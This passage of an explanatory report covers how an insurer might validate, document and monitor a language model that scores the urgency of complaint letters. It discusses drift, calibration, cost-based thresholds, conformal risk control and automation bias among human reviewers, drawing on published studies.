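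*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds automated labels to this test and uses prediction-powered inference to correct them with a few human labels. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error rate passed the tolerable limit at step 280. With one true label per step, the original test raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding 15 automated labels per step brought this forward to about step 500, or to 450 with the best labelling model. At the insurer's 50 drafts a week, even the best result would put the alarm more than three weeks after the limit was passed. The researchers accepted a relatively high risk of a false alarm, up to 25% over the whole period.

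### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

Some methods are meant to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The best-known, confidence-based performance estimation, treats each score as a probability. If 80% of letters with a score of 0.8 are urgent, and other scores are equally reliable, the insurer can add up the scores to estimate how many letters are urgent. If the scores add up to 475 for the flagged letters and 25 for the others, the expected recall is 475 out of 500, or 95%.

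The calculation is reliable only if the scores match how often letters are actually urgent. A language model may rank letters correctly by urgency even if the share of urgent letters among those it scores "0.8" is not 80%. The insurer would first have to use letters with reference answers to measure how often letters with each score are urgent, and repeat this after every model change.

The method fails under concept drift. When the new rule makes 100 more letters urgent, the scores don't change, so the estimate stays at 95% while true recall is 79%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) also warns that the method typically overestimates performance under concept drift.

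Disagreement between models can also be a sign of falling performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes methods that track how often alternative versions of a model disagree about new cases. More disagreement suggests that the cases are unlike those the model learned from. The insurer has no access to such versions, but it could send a sample of letters to a second provider's model. If the two models used to disagree on 4% of letters and now disagree on 9%, staff should read the letters on which the models disagree. This check would miss errors caused by a rule change if the instructions weren't updated, because both models would give the same wrong answer.

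Zhang, Cai and colleagues point out that methods without true labels can limit false alarms only by making assumptions about the model that are hard to check. When they gradually added noise to the images a model had to classify, such a method never raised an alarm, while the two tests that used a few true labels did. Estimates without labels can help the insurer decide which letters to read first, but they can't replace reading them.

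### When acting on an output hides whether it was right

The insurer can't rely on what later happens to its customers instead of audits, because the system affects what happens. If the system flags a letter from a family without heating, somebody sends an engineer the same day and the family comes to no harm. In the records, this looks the same as a false alarm. Auditors should therefore judge each letter by its contents, not by what happened later.

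When the system indicates that no action is needed, there may be no record of the correct answer. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses software that could report normal X-rays in the UK without a radiologist. Hospitals usually check quality by comparing readings, which is impossible if nobody else reads the image. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software reports as normal. Incident reports are not enough, in its view, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

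Pinterest faces the same problem with a model that detects low-quality content among items that simpler software could not classify. Like the insurer's system, the model gives each item a score, passes those below a threshold and sends the rest to people. Reviewers label the items they receive, but they see passed items only in audits. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, therefore record how each label was obtained and the item's chance of being audited. An audited item that had a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 items. With this weighting, they estimate that the model misses 13.2% of low-quality items, slightly less than its predecessor, while passing 42% of all items, up from 20%.

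The researchers also used six months of past data to test what happens when a model learns from such labels. An unchanged model missed an average of 21.7% of low-quality items when it passed the lower-scoring half of items. Monthly retraining on a balanced selection reduced this to 13.3%, though part of the gain may come from more training data. A model retrained mainly on its known errors missed 72% in the last month, compared with 16% for one retrained on a random selection.

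The insurer does not retrain its hosted model, but it can make the same mistake when it revises its instructions. Of the errors it knows about in a month, 525 are ordinary letters that the system flagged, and perhaps two are urgent letters that an audit found in the queue. Trying to fix the errors on this list will mostly make the system flag fewer letters, so the list will get shorter while more urgent letters wait in the queue. The team can avoid this by weighting each error by the number of letters it stands for and how much harm it does.

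## What should be written down about the limits of use?

The insurer's system caught 95% of the urgent letters in a test of one version, with one set of instructions, on last year's post. A year from now, the people who ran the test may have changed jobs, and a new manager may know only the 95% figure. The insurer therefore needs a written record of the system's operating limits, the conditions outside which the validation does not hold. The record should be short and plain enough for someone who had no part in the test to understand.

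### A sample record

| Entry | Urgency scoring of complaint letters |
|---|---|
| Decision | A person reads letters that score at or above the threshold the same day. The rest wait up to two weeks. |
| System | Provider's snapshot of 3 August 2026, default temperature, reasoning on; instructions version 7; scanning software version 4.2 |
| Tested on | 6,000 random letters from last year, 300 of them urgent, all in English or Spanish |
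| Not tested on | Other languages, emails, letters after a flood or similar event |
| Urgent letters caught | Total 285 of 300 (95%); typed English 204 of 210 (97%); handwritten English 56 of 60 (93%); Spanish 25 of 30 (83%); risk to life 30 of 30 |
| Known failures | Calm letters with the urgent fact near the end; letters whose second page the scanner drops |
| Excluded uses | Drafting replies, deciding claims, assessing staff |
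| Extra checks | A Spanish-speaking clerk skims unflagged Spanish letters. Letters in other languages go straight to a person. |
| Threshold | 0.35. Only the head of complaints may change it. |
| Monitoring | Daily test prompts; weekly audit of 50 unflagged letters; 1,000 old letters rerun after every change |
| Approval ends | On 12 October 2027, or earlier if the system changes without passing the change plan, a new rule alters what counts as urgent, or audits over a quarter suggest more than 75 missed urgent letters a month |
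| After that | Clerks sort the letters by hand |

The results by group matter because the overall rate of 95% doesn't show the weaker result for Spanish letters. The system caught 83% of the urgent Spanish letters, just below the insurer's pass mark of 85%, but there were only 30 of them, so the confidence interval runs from 66% to 93%. The insurer could send every Spanish letter to the same-day team. But if a tenth of all letters are in Spanish, the team's load would rise from 1,000 letters a month to about 1,900, and it can handle only 1,500. Having a clerk skim the unflagged Spanish letters would cost less.

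The untested cases are easy to leave out because nobody has results to report for them, but without that entry a reader might assume that the 95% also applies to emails. The last two entries keep the approval from continuing by default. A fuller record, such as the application template in *TechOps* (2025), written with the EU's AI Act in mind, would also cover infrastructure, staff training and incidents.

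### Where the entries come from

Most of these entries come from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish one or two pages with every model, giving its version, intended uses, decision thresholds and test results for different groups of people. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the entry for out-of-scope uses. One of the example cards describes a model that scores comments for toxicity, and lists moderation without human involvement as out of scope. This card also shows why the version number matters, because the first version of the model did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated such words much more evenly.

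Providers of large models now publish longer documents called system cards, which focus on dangerous abilities, misuse and safeguards. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 is one. The insurer can learn from a system card about failures that it would not have found with its own few hundred letters.

Automated driving adds a rule for what happens at the limit. Engineers define an operational design domain for each driving system, which is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. If the car is about to leave those conditions, the system prompts the driver to take over or, at higher levels of automation, brings the car to a safe stop. A model card lists unsuitable uses but doesn't normally prescribe a response. The insurer's record should include a response for every limit, usually handing the case to a person. The comparison is imperfect because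 a car can measure its speed and detect rain, but no sensor recognises an unfamiliar kind of complaint.

US medical-device rules require makers to state a device's intended use, including the patients and conditions it is for. A major change to the device or its use generally requires a new review. Since 2022, US law has explicitly allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan for changes they expect to make. The plan describes each change, the tests it must undergo, the results it must achieve, and the risks. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

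The insurer can agree in advance how to respond to the provider's future changes, even though it can't list them. Its change plan might allow a new snapshot if the snapshot meets the insurer's original pass marks in a test with 300 fresh urgent letters. The head of complaints could then approve a successful replacement within a day, which helps when the provider gives only 60 days' notice. Anything outside the plan, such as scoring emails, would need its own validation.

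### Why the provider's document is not enough

The provider could not fill in most of the insurer's record, because it doesn't know that the scanner drops pages or how many letters the staff can read in a day. It also has to describe the purpose of a general-purpose model broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. It tightened one criterion because earlier editions had given credit for descriptions of a model's abilities as vague as "text generation".

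A deployer also has trouble getting answers about what the document leaves out. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 publications with evidence on their use. They note that a team can ask its own company's developers to explain a confusing passage, but that this is difficult or impossible when another company built the model. The insurer also cannot confirm that the provider's published results came from the model it receives.

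The insurer should still read the provider's documents, especially for prohibited uses. All 13 companies in the index state which uses they forbid, and the insurer should add any relevant ones to its own list of excluded uses.

### From a written limit to a working control

The written limit has no effect unless something stops the system from scoring a letter that falls outside it, such as one in Ukrainian. A conventional credit program may reject an application with no income figure, but a general-purpose model will usually return a plausible score for such a letter, and possibly for a blank page. The insurer therefore has to enforce its limits outside the model, with ordinary software where possible.

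| Written limit | Control |
|---|---|
| English and Spanish only | Software identifies the language first and sends other letters to a person |
| Snapshot of 3 August 2026 | Software compares the model name in each response with the record and stops scoring if they differ |
| Urgency scoring only | The staff screen shows a score and has no box for other questions |
| Threshold set by the head of complaints | Only that person's login can change it |
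| Approval ends on 12 October 2027 | From that date, software sends all letters to the clerks |

*Policy Cards* (2025) argues that existing documents describe AI systems without setting binding rules for their use, and proposes a format that software can read. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) likewise recommends machine-readable system cards, because they make it much easier for an organisation to check a system against its own rules before deployment and while the system runs.

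These controls can fail too. The language check may pass a letter that begins with a printed English form and continues in Ukrainian, and the model name can still match after the model has changed. The insurer should test each control with cases it ought to stop, including difficult ones like the half-English letter.

Limits that depend on the meaning of a letter are the hardest to enforce. Suppose the insurer receives 200 letters a month that threaten legal action and wants a person to read every one. A search for the word "solicitor" would miss many of them. A second language model that recognised 90% would still miss 20 a month. The insurer could tell the scoring model to decline to score such letters, but a model that misreads a letter's urgency may also misread the threat.

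Staff can also bypass the system. If they have access to a general chatbot, somebody may paste in a letter and ask whether to pay the claim. The chatbot will answer, and none of the controls in the table will detect this. The insurer can restrict access to the chatbot or train its staff, but it can't remove the model's ability to do the excluded task.

### Are such documents complete, and does anyone use them?

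Deployers rarely publish their own records, so most of the evidence concerns model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards from October 2022. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of them, but the limitations section in only 17.4% and the evaluation section in 15.4%. The rates were higher for the 100 most popular models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. But most of their limitations sections included general disclaimers, such as that the model was "not intended for production".

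Cards have become more common since then. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Of these models, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had some safety information. Much of that information was warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without the tests or conditions behind them. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how often its card mentioned governance topics, so a buyer can't assume that a widely used model is well documented.

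Other counts are similar. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 sampled cards named out-of-scope uses, and that many cards mentioned limitations but few described them in depth. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found technical limitations listed for 16.7% of about 98,000 models, although it counted entries in automatically generated inventories rather than the text of the cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face have a card, and that the median card is 238 words long. The insurer's sample record is about the same length, so brevity alone is not the problem.

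The transparency index also covers companies that sell hosted models. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same. The individual results are more useful to a deployer. All 13 companies publish a log of changes, but six publish no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Twelve publish test results on their models' abilities, but only two of those release the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Scores ranged from 14 to 95, so a buyer who cares about documentation has some choice. The three highest scores went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses.

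Even a complete document may go unread. Every expert interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) doubted that analysts without machine-learning training would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. One said that some people consult documentation only when they run into trouble. The researchers then built a card with plainer language and charts that also let readers test the model on their own sentences, and 18 of 20 analysts found it easier to understand.

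In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. Some worked from a full report and others from a short card on the system's risks and benefits. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is decent evidence for keeping the record short, though writing an email in an experiment is easier than stopping a system that colleagues rely on.

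There is less evidence that documentation changes how people use a model. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads rose moderately compared with similar models, but download counts do not measure whether users respected the limits. Winecoff and Bogen describe an experiment in which practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognised the same concerns when asked, and both groups struggled to turn them into a plan. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that there is limited direct evidence that documentation improves governance.

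### When the record becomes a formality

Research supports the worry that the record will become a form nobody reads. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that documentation has become more routine, and that some companies count it towards staff performance targets. But responsibility for it is often unclear, fast-changing models make it hard to keep current, and practitioners fear that it will become a compliance exercise. Winecoff and Bogen add that people short of time copy text from documents about other systems. If the insurer's staff copied the scoring record to get drafted replies approved, the copy would be worse than no record, because it would look as if somebody had tested the drafts.

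The best way to keep the record current is to make the system depend on it. If the software reads the permitted languages, snapshot, threshold and expiry date from the record, an outdated snapshot name stops the scoring, and somebody has to correct the entry that day. Winecoff and Bogen likewise suggest that structured entries can trigger a review or a required safeguard, though they warn that fixed categories can oversimplify risks.

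Software can't tell whether the list of known failures is honest, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's reliability depends on the person who writes it. Software can fill in version numbers, but a person has to explain why Spanish letters get an extra check. Somebody outside the project could test the failure list and the explanations by giving a new employee the record, ten letters and a few proposed uses, and asking which of them the record allows.

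The insurer can also count how often the record changes a decision. If, after a year, no one has referred a letter to a person, delayed an upgrade or refused a new use because of the record, people are probably ignoring it.

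## Where should the model's decision end and a person's begin?

In the insurer's record, the decision threshold is 0.35, and a person reads any letter scoring at or above it the same day. A lower threshold would catch more urgent letters, but staff would have to read more ordinary ones ahead of their turn. The model can estimate how likely a letter is to be urgent but not how bad each kind of mistake is, and the right threshold depends on both.

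### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a letter is urgent. If the insurer sends the letter to a person, the expected cost is (1 − p) · C(needless review). If it leaves the letter in the queue, the expected cost is p · C(missed case). Sending it to a person is the cheaper choice when:

(1 − p) · C(needless review) < p · C(missed case)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C(needless review) / [C(needless review) + C(missed case)]

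If missing a case is 50 times as bad as a needless review, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A person should then read a letter even if it is 97% likely to be ordinary. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general form of this rule and gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The costs don't have to be in money, and only their ratio matters. But they must be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan warns that people often get this wrong. The insurer would make this mistake if it counted the full reading time as the cost of a needless review, because staff read every letter eventually. It should count only the disruption of reading the letter today, including any delay to urgent letters behind it.

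### Comparing thresholds

The insurer can test other thresholds on letters it has already scored, without rerunning the model. The system currently flags 1,000 letters a month and catches 475 of the 500 urgent ones. Suppose 15 of the 25 urgent letters it misses (rather than the 20 assumed in the audit example) are among the 1,000 that score just below the threshold.

| Letters flagged | Urgent letters caught | Urgent letters missed | Needless reviews |
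|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 475 | 25 | 525 |
| 1,400 | 485 | 15 | 915 |
| 2,000 | 490 | 10 | 1,510 |

Flagging 2,000 letters instead of 1,000 catches 15 more urgent letters but adds 985 needless reviews, or about 66 for each urgent letter caught. The change is worthwhile only if missing an urgent letter is at least about 66 times as bad as a needless review. If it is 50 times as bad, flagging 1,400 letters is worthwhile but flagging 2,000 is not, because the first 400 extra letters include ten urgent ones (39 needless reviews for each) and the next 600 include only five (119 for each).

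The estimates of how many needless reviews it takes to catch one more urgent letter are uncertain because they depend on very few urgent letters. The insurer's test of 6,000 letters would contain about 600 from the band between the top and bottom rows, and only nine of those would be urgent. The confidence interval for the estimate of 66 needless reviews per urgent letter runs from about 34 to 125. If the insurer would accept up to 50 needless reviews to avoid missing one urgent letter, the test can't show whether it should flag 2,000 letters.

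Testing cannot determine the ratio, because it depends on a value judgement about how much worse it is for a family to wait two weeks without heating than for staff to read ordinary letters early. A named person should make that judgement, in this case the head of complaints. A manager who chooses to flag 1,000 letters rather than 2,000, with enough staff for either, has implicitly judged a missed letter to be less bad than 66 needless reviews.

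The insurer also has an interest in the answer, since a low estimate of harm to customers makes more automation look acceptable. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), which proposes a way to account for the costs and risks of language-model systems, therefore recommends that operators count harm to everyone affected, publish their figures with reasons, and involve others in setting them. It also recommends leaving the most severe harms out of the calculation and capping their probability instead. The insurer already does something like this by requiring that the system miss none of the test letters that mention a risk to life. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments, but its point about the operator's interest doesn't depend on any.

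Staff capacity limits the choice of threshold. The same-day team can read 1,500 letters a month, so if the system flagged 2,000, about 500 would wait, some of them urgent. The insurer should first work out which threshold it would choose with enough staff, and then how many more urgent letters wait because of the shortage. If it considers one missed letter as bad as 150 needless reviews, it would want to flag at least 2,000 letters. The person who controls the budget should know that the limit of 1,500 leaves up to five more urgent letters a month in the queue.

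### Calibration

The cost rule needs a probability, but the model returns a score. Scores are calibrated if 2% of the letters scored 0.02 are urgent, 35% of those scored 0.35 are urgent, and so on. The insurer's scores clearly aren't calibrated, since only ten of the 400 letters scored just below 0.35, or 2.5%, are urgent. Applying the 2% rule to the raw scores, with a threshold of 0.02, might flag nearly every letter.

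A model's probability estimates can be badly calibrated and still rank cases well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. Its estimates averaged 62% on the 87 valid problems, but it solved only nine (10%). The problems it solved did tend to have higher estimates (AUC 0.71). It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and five of the other 70. The estimates were too high to use as probabilities, but they were a reasonable guide to which problems to try first.

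The Brier score, a common measure of such estimates, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by estimating 50% for every conjecture. The Brier score is not enough on its own when one outcome is rare. If the insurer's model gave every letter a 5% chance of being urgent, it would be perfectly calibrated on average and have a Brier score of 0.0475, but its estimates would be useless for sorting letters.

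If the model ranks letters well, the insurer can correct its probabilities by replacing each score with the measured share of urgent letters at that score. Elkan likewise recommends finding the threshold from data when a model ranks cases correctly but gives poor probabilities.

The repaired probabilities hold only while urgent letters are as common as they were in the sample. If their share changes from b to b′, and urgent and ordinary letters otherwise look the same as before, Elkan's result gives the new probability p′:

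p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

In the insurer's first test set, a third of the letters were urgent, compared with 5% in the ordinary post. A group of letters with a 10% chance of being urgent in the test set therefore has only a 1.2% chance in the ordinary post, which is below the 2% threshold. In a cold January, when 10% of letters are urgent, a letter that normally has a 2% chance has about a 4% chance. If costs are unchanged, the insurer should then flag more letters, just when the same-day team is busiest.

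### Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement

The urgency score is a form of stated confidence, because the model just writes a number. The quality of stated confidence varies greatly between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest models in the study.

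If a model states nearly the same confidence for every answer, any threshold would send almost all of its answers to a person or almost none. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models each of 41 questions three times, using invented finance and insurance files. When GPT-5.6-sol received only the relevant documents, it stated a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98%, but only 83% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more, and the answers in its top confidence band had an average confidence of 94.5% and were right 94.8% of the time. The automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, so the overconfidence may be smaller than it looks.

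Calibration can also differ by language. In *MSQA* (2026), a set of questions about particular cultures in their own languages, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The insurer should check calibration separately for Spanish letters.

Token probabilities are an alternative to stated confidence if the interface returns them. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the two for the same answers from five small open-weight models on four sets of questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.70. Token probabilities had an AUC of 0.57 when calculated after the bare question, but 0.76 when calculated after the full instructions that had produced the answer. Because the wording around the question can change which signal works better, the insurer would have to test token probabilities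 with the exact instructions it uses every day.

A third approach is to ask the same question many times and treat agreement as confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, but weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller check with newer models, the corresponding error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

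Asking a second provider's model doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of the science questions wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong answer. If the scanner drops the page that mentions an operation, ten runs and two providers' models will probably all classify the letter as ordinary.

Most of this evidence comes from exam-style questions, and much of it concerns whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The insurer's decision depends on low probabilities, where the scores have to distinguish a 1% chance that a letter is urgent from a 3% chance. The insurer can find out whether they do only by testing them on its own letters.

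### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means letting a system decide the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Plotting selective risk against coverage at different confidence thresholds gives a risk–coverage curve. If the confidence signal is useful, the error rate falls as the system keeps fewer cases.

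*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a model's error rates at different confidence levels in a test with 1,218 prompts. The model was wrong on 7.3% of all prompts, on 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about, and on none of the most confident 35%. That last group had 427 prompts, so by the rule of three its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

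Two models with nearly equal accuracy can have different curves. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. For the agent and its human reviewers together to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference in staffing needs. The calculation assumes a certain accuracy for the reviewers, which the insurer would need to measure.

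Selective risk, like overall accuracy, is misleading for the insurer's letters because so few of them are urgent. When the system flags 1,000 letters, only 0.28% of the 9,000 left in the queue are urgent. The insurer should instead plot the share of urgent letters that the system misses.

### Conformal risk control

A threshold that missed 5% of urgent letters in a test may miss more in use, partly because somebody chose it for doing well on those letters. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), allows for this. It adds one imaginary worst-case result to the test. If n is the number of urgent letters in the test and α is the highest acceptable miss rate, the insurer picks the highest threshold for which:

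(urgent letters missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 300 urgent letters and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss at most 14. The current threshold missed 15, and adding one to both counts gives 16/301, or 5.3%, so the insurer would have to lower it slightly. The method requires no assumptions about the model, and the scores don't have to be calibrated. If the scores are poor, though, the insurer can stay within its limit only by flagging a great many letters.

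The guarantee limits missed urgent letters to 5% on average across many possible sets of 300 letters, but the threshold chosen from one particular set could miss 6% or 7%. Related methods instead keep the miss rate below a limit with high probability. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%, the insurer could accept at most eight misses in 300. The threshold that flags 1,400 letters would miss about nine, so it would meet the average limit but not the stricter one.

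The guarantee also doesn't apply to each group separately. The current threshold missed five of the 30 urgent Spanish letters, or 17%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) extends the method to set limits for separate groups, but a limit based on 30 letters would be loose.

The basic method also requires an error measure that can't rise as the threshold falls. Missed letters meet this condition, but selective risk doesn't, because if a lower threshold moves one more ordinary letter out of the queue, the share of urgent letters among those left rises slightly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for measures that don't meet the condition.

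Drift breaks the guarantee, which assumes that the test letters and the next letter are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. In the earlier example of a new rule that makes 100 more letters a month urgent, the miss rate rises from 5% to 21%, and the original calculation doesn't reveal the rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit loosens as new cases become less like the old ones, but the insurer can't know by how much without new reference answers.

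If only the mix of letters has changed, and the insurer knows the new mix, it can reweight the test to match. Suppose the Spanish share of urgent letters rises from 10% to 20%. At the error rates in the insurer's record, the overall miss rate would rise from 5% to 6.3%, so the insurer would need a lower threshold to stay within its limit. Reweighting can't correct for a new rule that changes which letters are urgent.

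### After a model change

A threshold is valid only for the model, instructions and settings that produced the scores. Suppose a new snapshot ranks the letters just as the old one did but scores each one a fifth lower. Its AUC is the same, but a letter that used to score 0.40 now scores 0.32, which is below the threshold of 0.35, so it waits in the queue. The insurer would have to lower the threshold to 0.28 to flag the same letters.

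Real updates can also change the ranking and the calibration. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, can make calibration worse. Changing a model's settings can matter too. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard setting.

The insurer should therefore rerun its regression set after each change and count the letters that cross the threshold in either direction. If it chooses a new threshold, it has to confirm it on fresh letters. Chatrath and colleagues require this too, and when a threshold fails, they don't allow anyone to adjust it using the letters that exposed the failure.

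The head of complaints doesn't have to repeat the value judgement for each new model. If it is on record that one missed letter is as bad as 50 needless reviews, staff can work out the matching score themselves.

### When every case needs a person

For some tasks, no threshold is acceptable, and the cost rule can lead to that conclusion. When the model flags 2,000 letters, the other 8,000 contain ten urgent ones, or one for every 799 ordinary letters. If the insurer judged a missed urgent letter to be more than about 800 times as costly as a needless review, somebody should read all the post the same day.

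The insurer may also have tested too few letters for the limit it wants. To keep the miss rate below one in 1,000, conformal risk control would require a test with at least 999 urgent letters, even if the model missed none, and the insurer has tested 300. A threshold is also unjustified for letters outside the operating limits, such as those in Ukrainian, because nobody has tested what their scores mean.

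A person needs to decide on actions that are hard to reverse, however confident the model is. Abbas and colleagues separate writing text from the authority to act, so a system may draft the explanation of a refund but not issue the refund without a separate check. The insurer might still automate refunds of up to £50, since it can calculate what a wrong payment would cost and cap the total. It can't calculate or cap the harm of wrongly refusing a claim for an operation or cancelling a policy.

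Until the insurer has a tested score that separates sound drafts from unsound ones, staff should also check every drafted reply before it goes out, because a single unsupported promise makes a draft unacceptable.

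## Do human reviewers catch the errors, and who answers for them?

The insurer's staff read every flagged letter and check every drafted reply, but this protects customers only if the staff notice the model's errors. People tend to defer to automated systems and check less for themselves, which is known as automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a clerk skims an unflagged letter and misses the operation date. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a complaint handler sends a draft that promises £400 although the policy on the same screen excludes the claim.

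### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results; 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

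People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, and its AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were right about the reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. For the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

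Few of those experiments used generative AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself, with AI agents finding and reading the papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports much the same pattern across 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments.

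Averages like these don't show what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that tested this. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice was unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants looked at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. A model that is wrong half the time is much worse than anything the insurer would approve, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the flawed advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they were trained and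 free to ignore it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that the model made itself. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time.

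Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI's sources seemed to support its wrong one. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. A drafted reply that quotes a policy clause could mislead the insurer's handlers in the same way.

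A very accurate AI system may rarely make specialists less accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists were less accurate after AI advice in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

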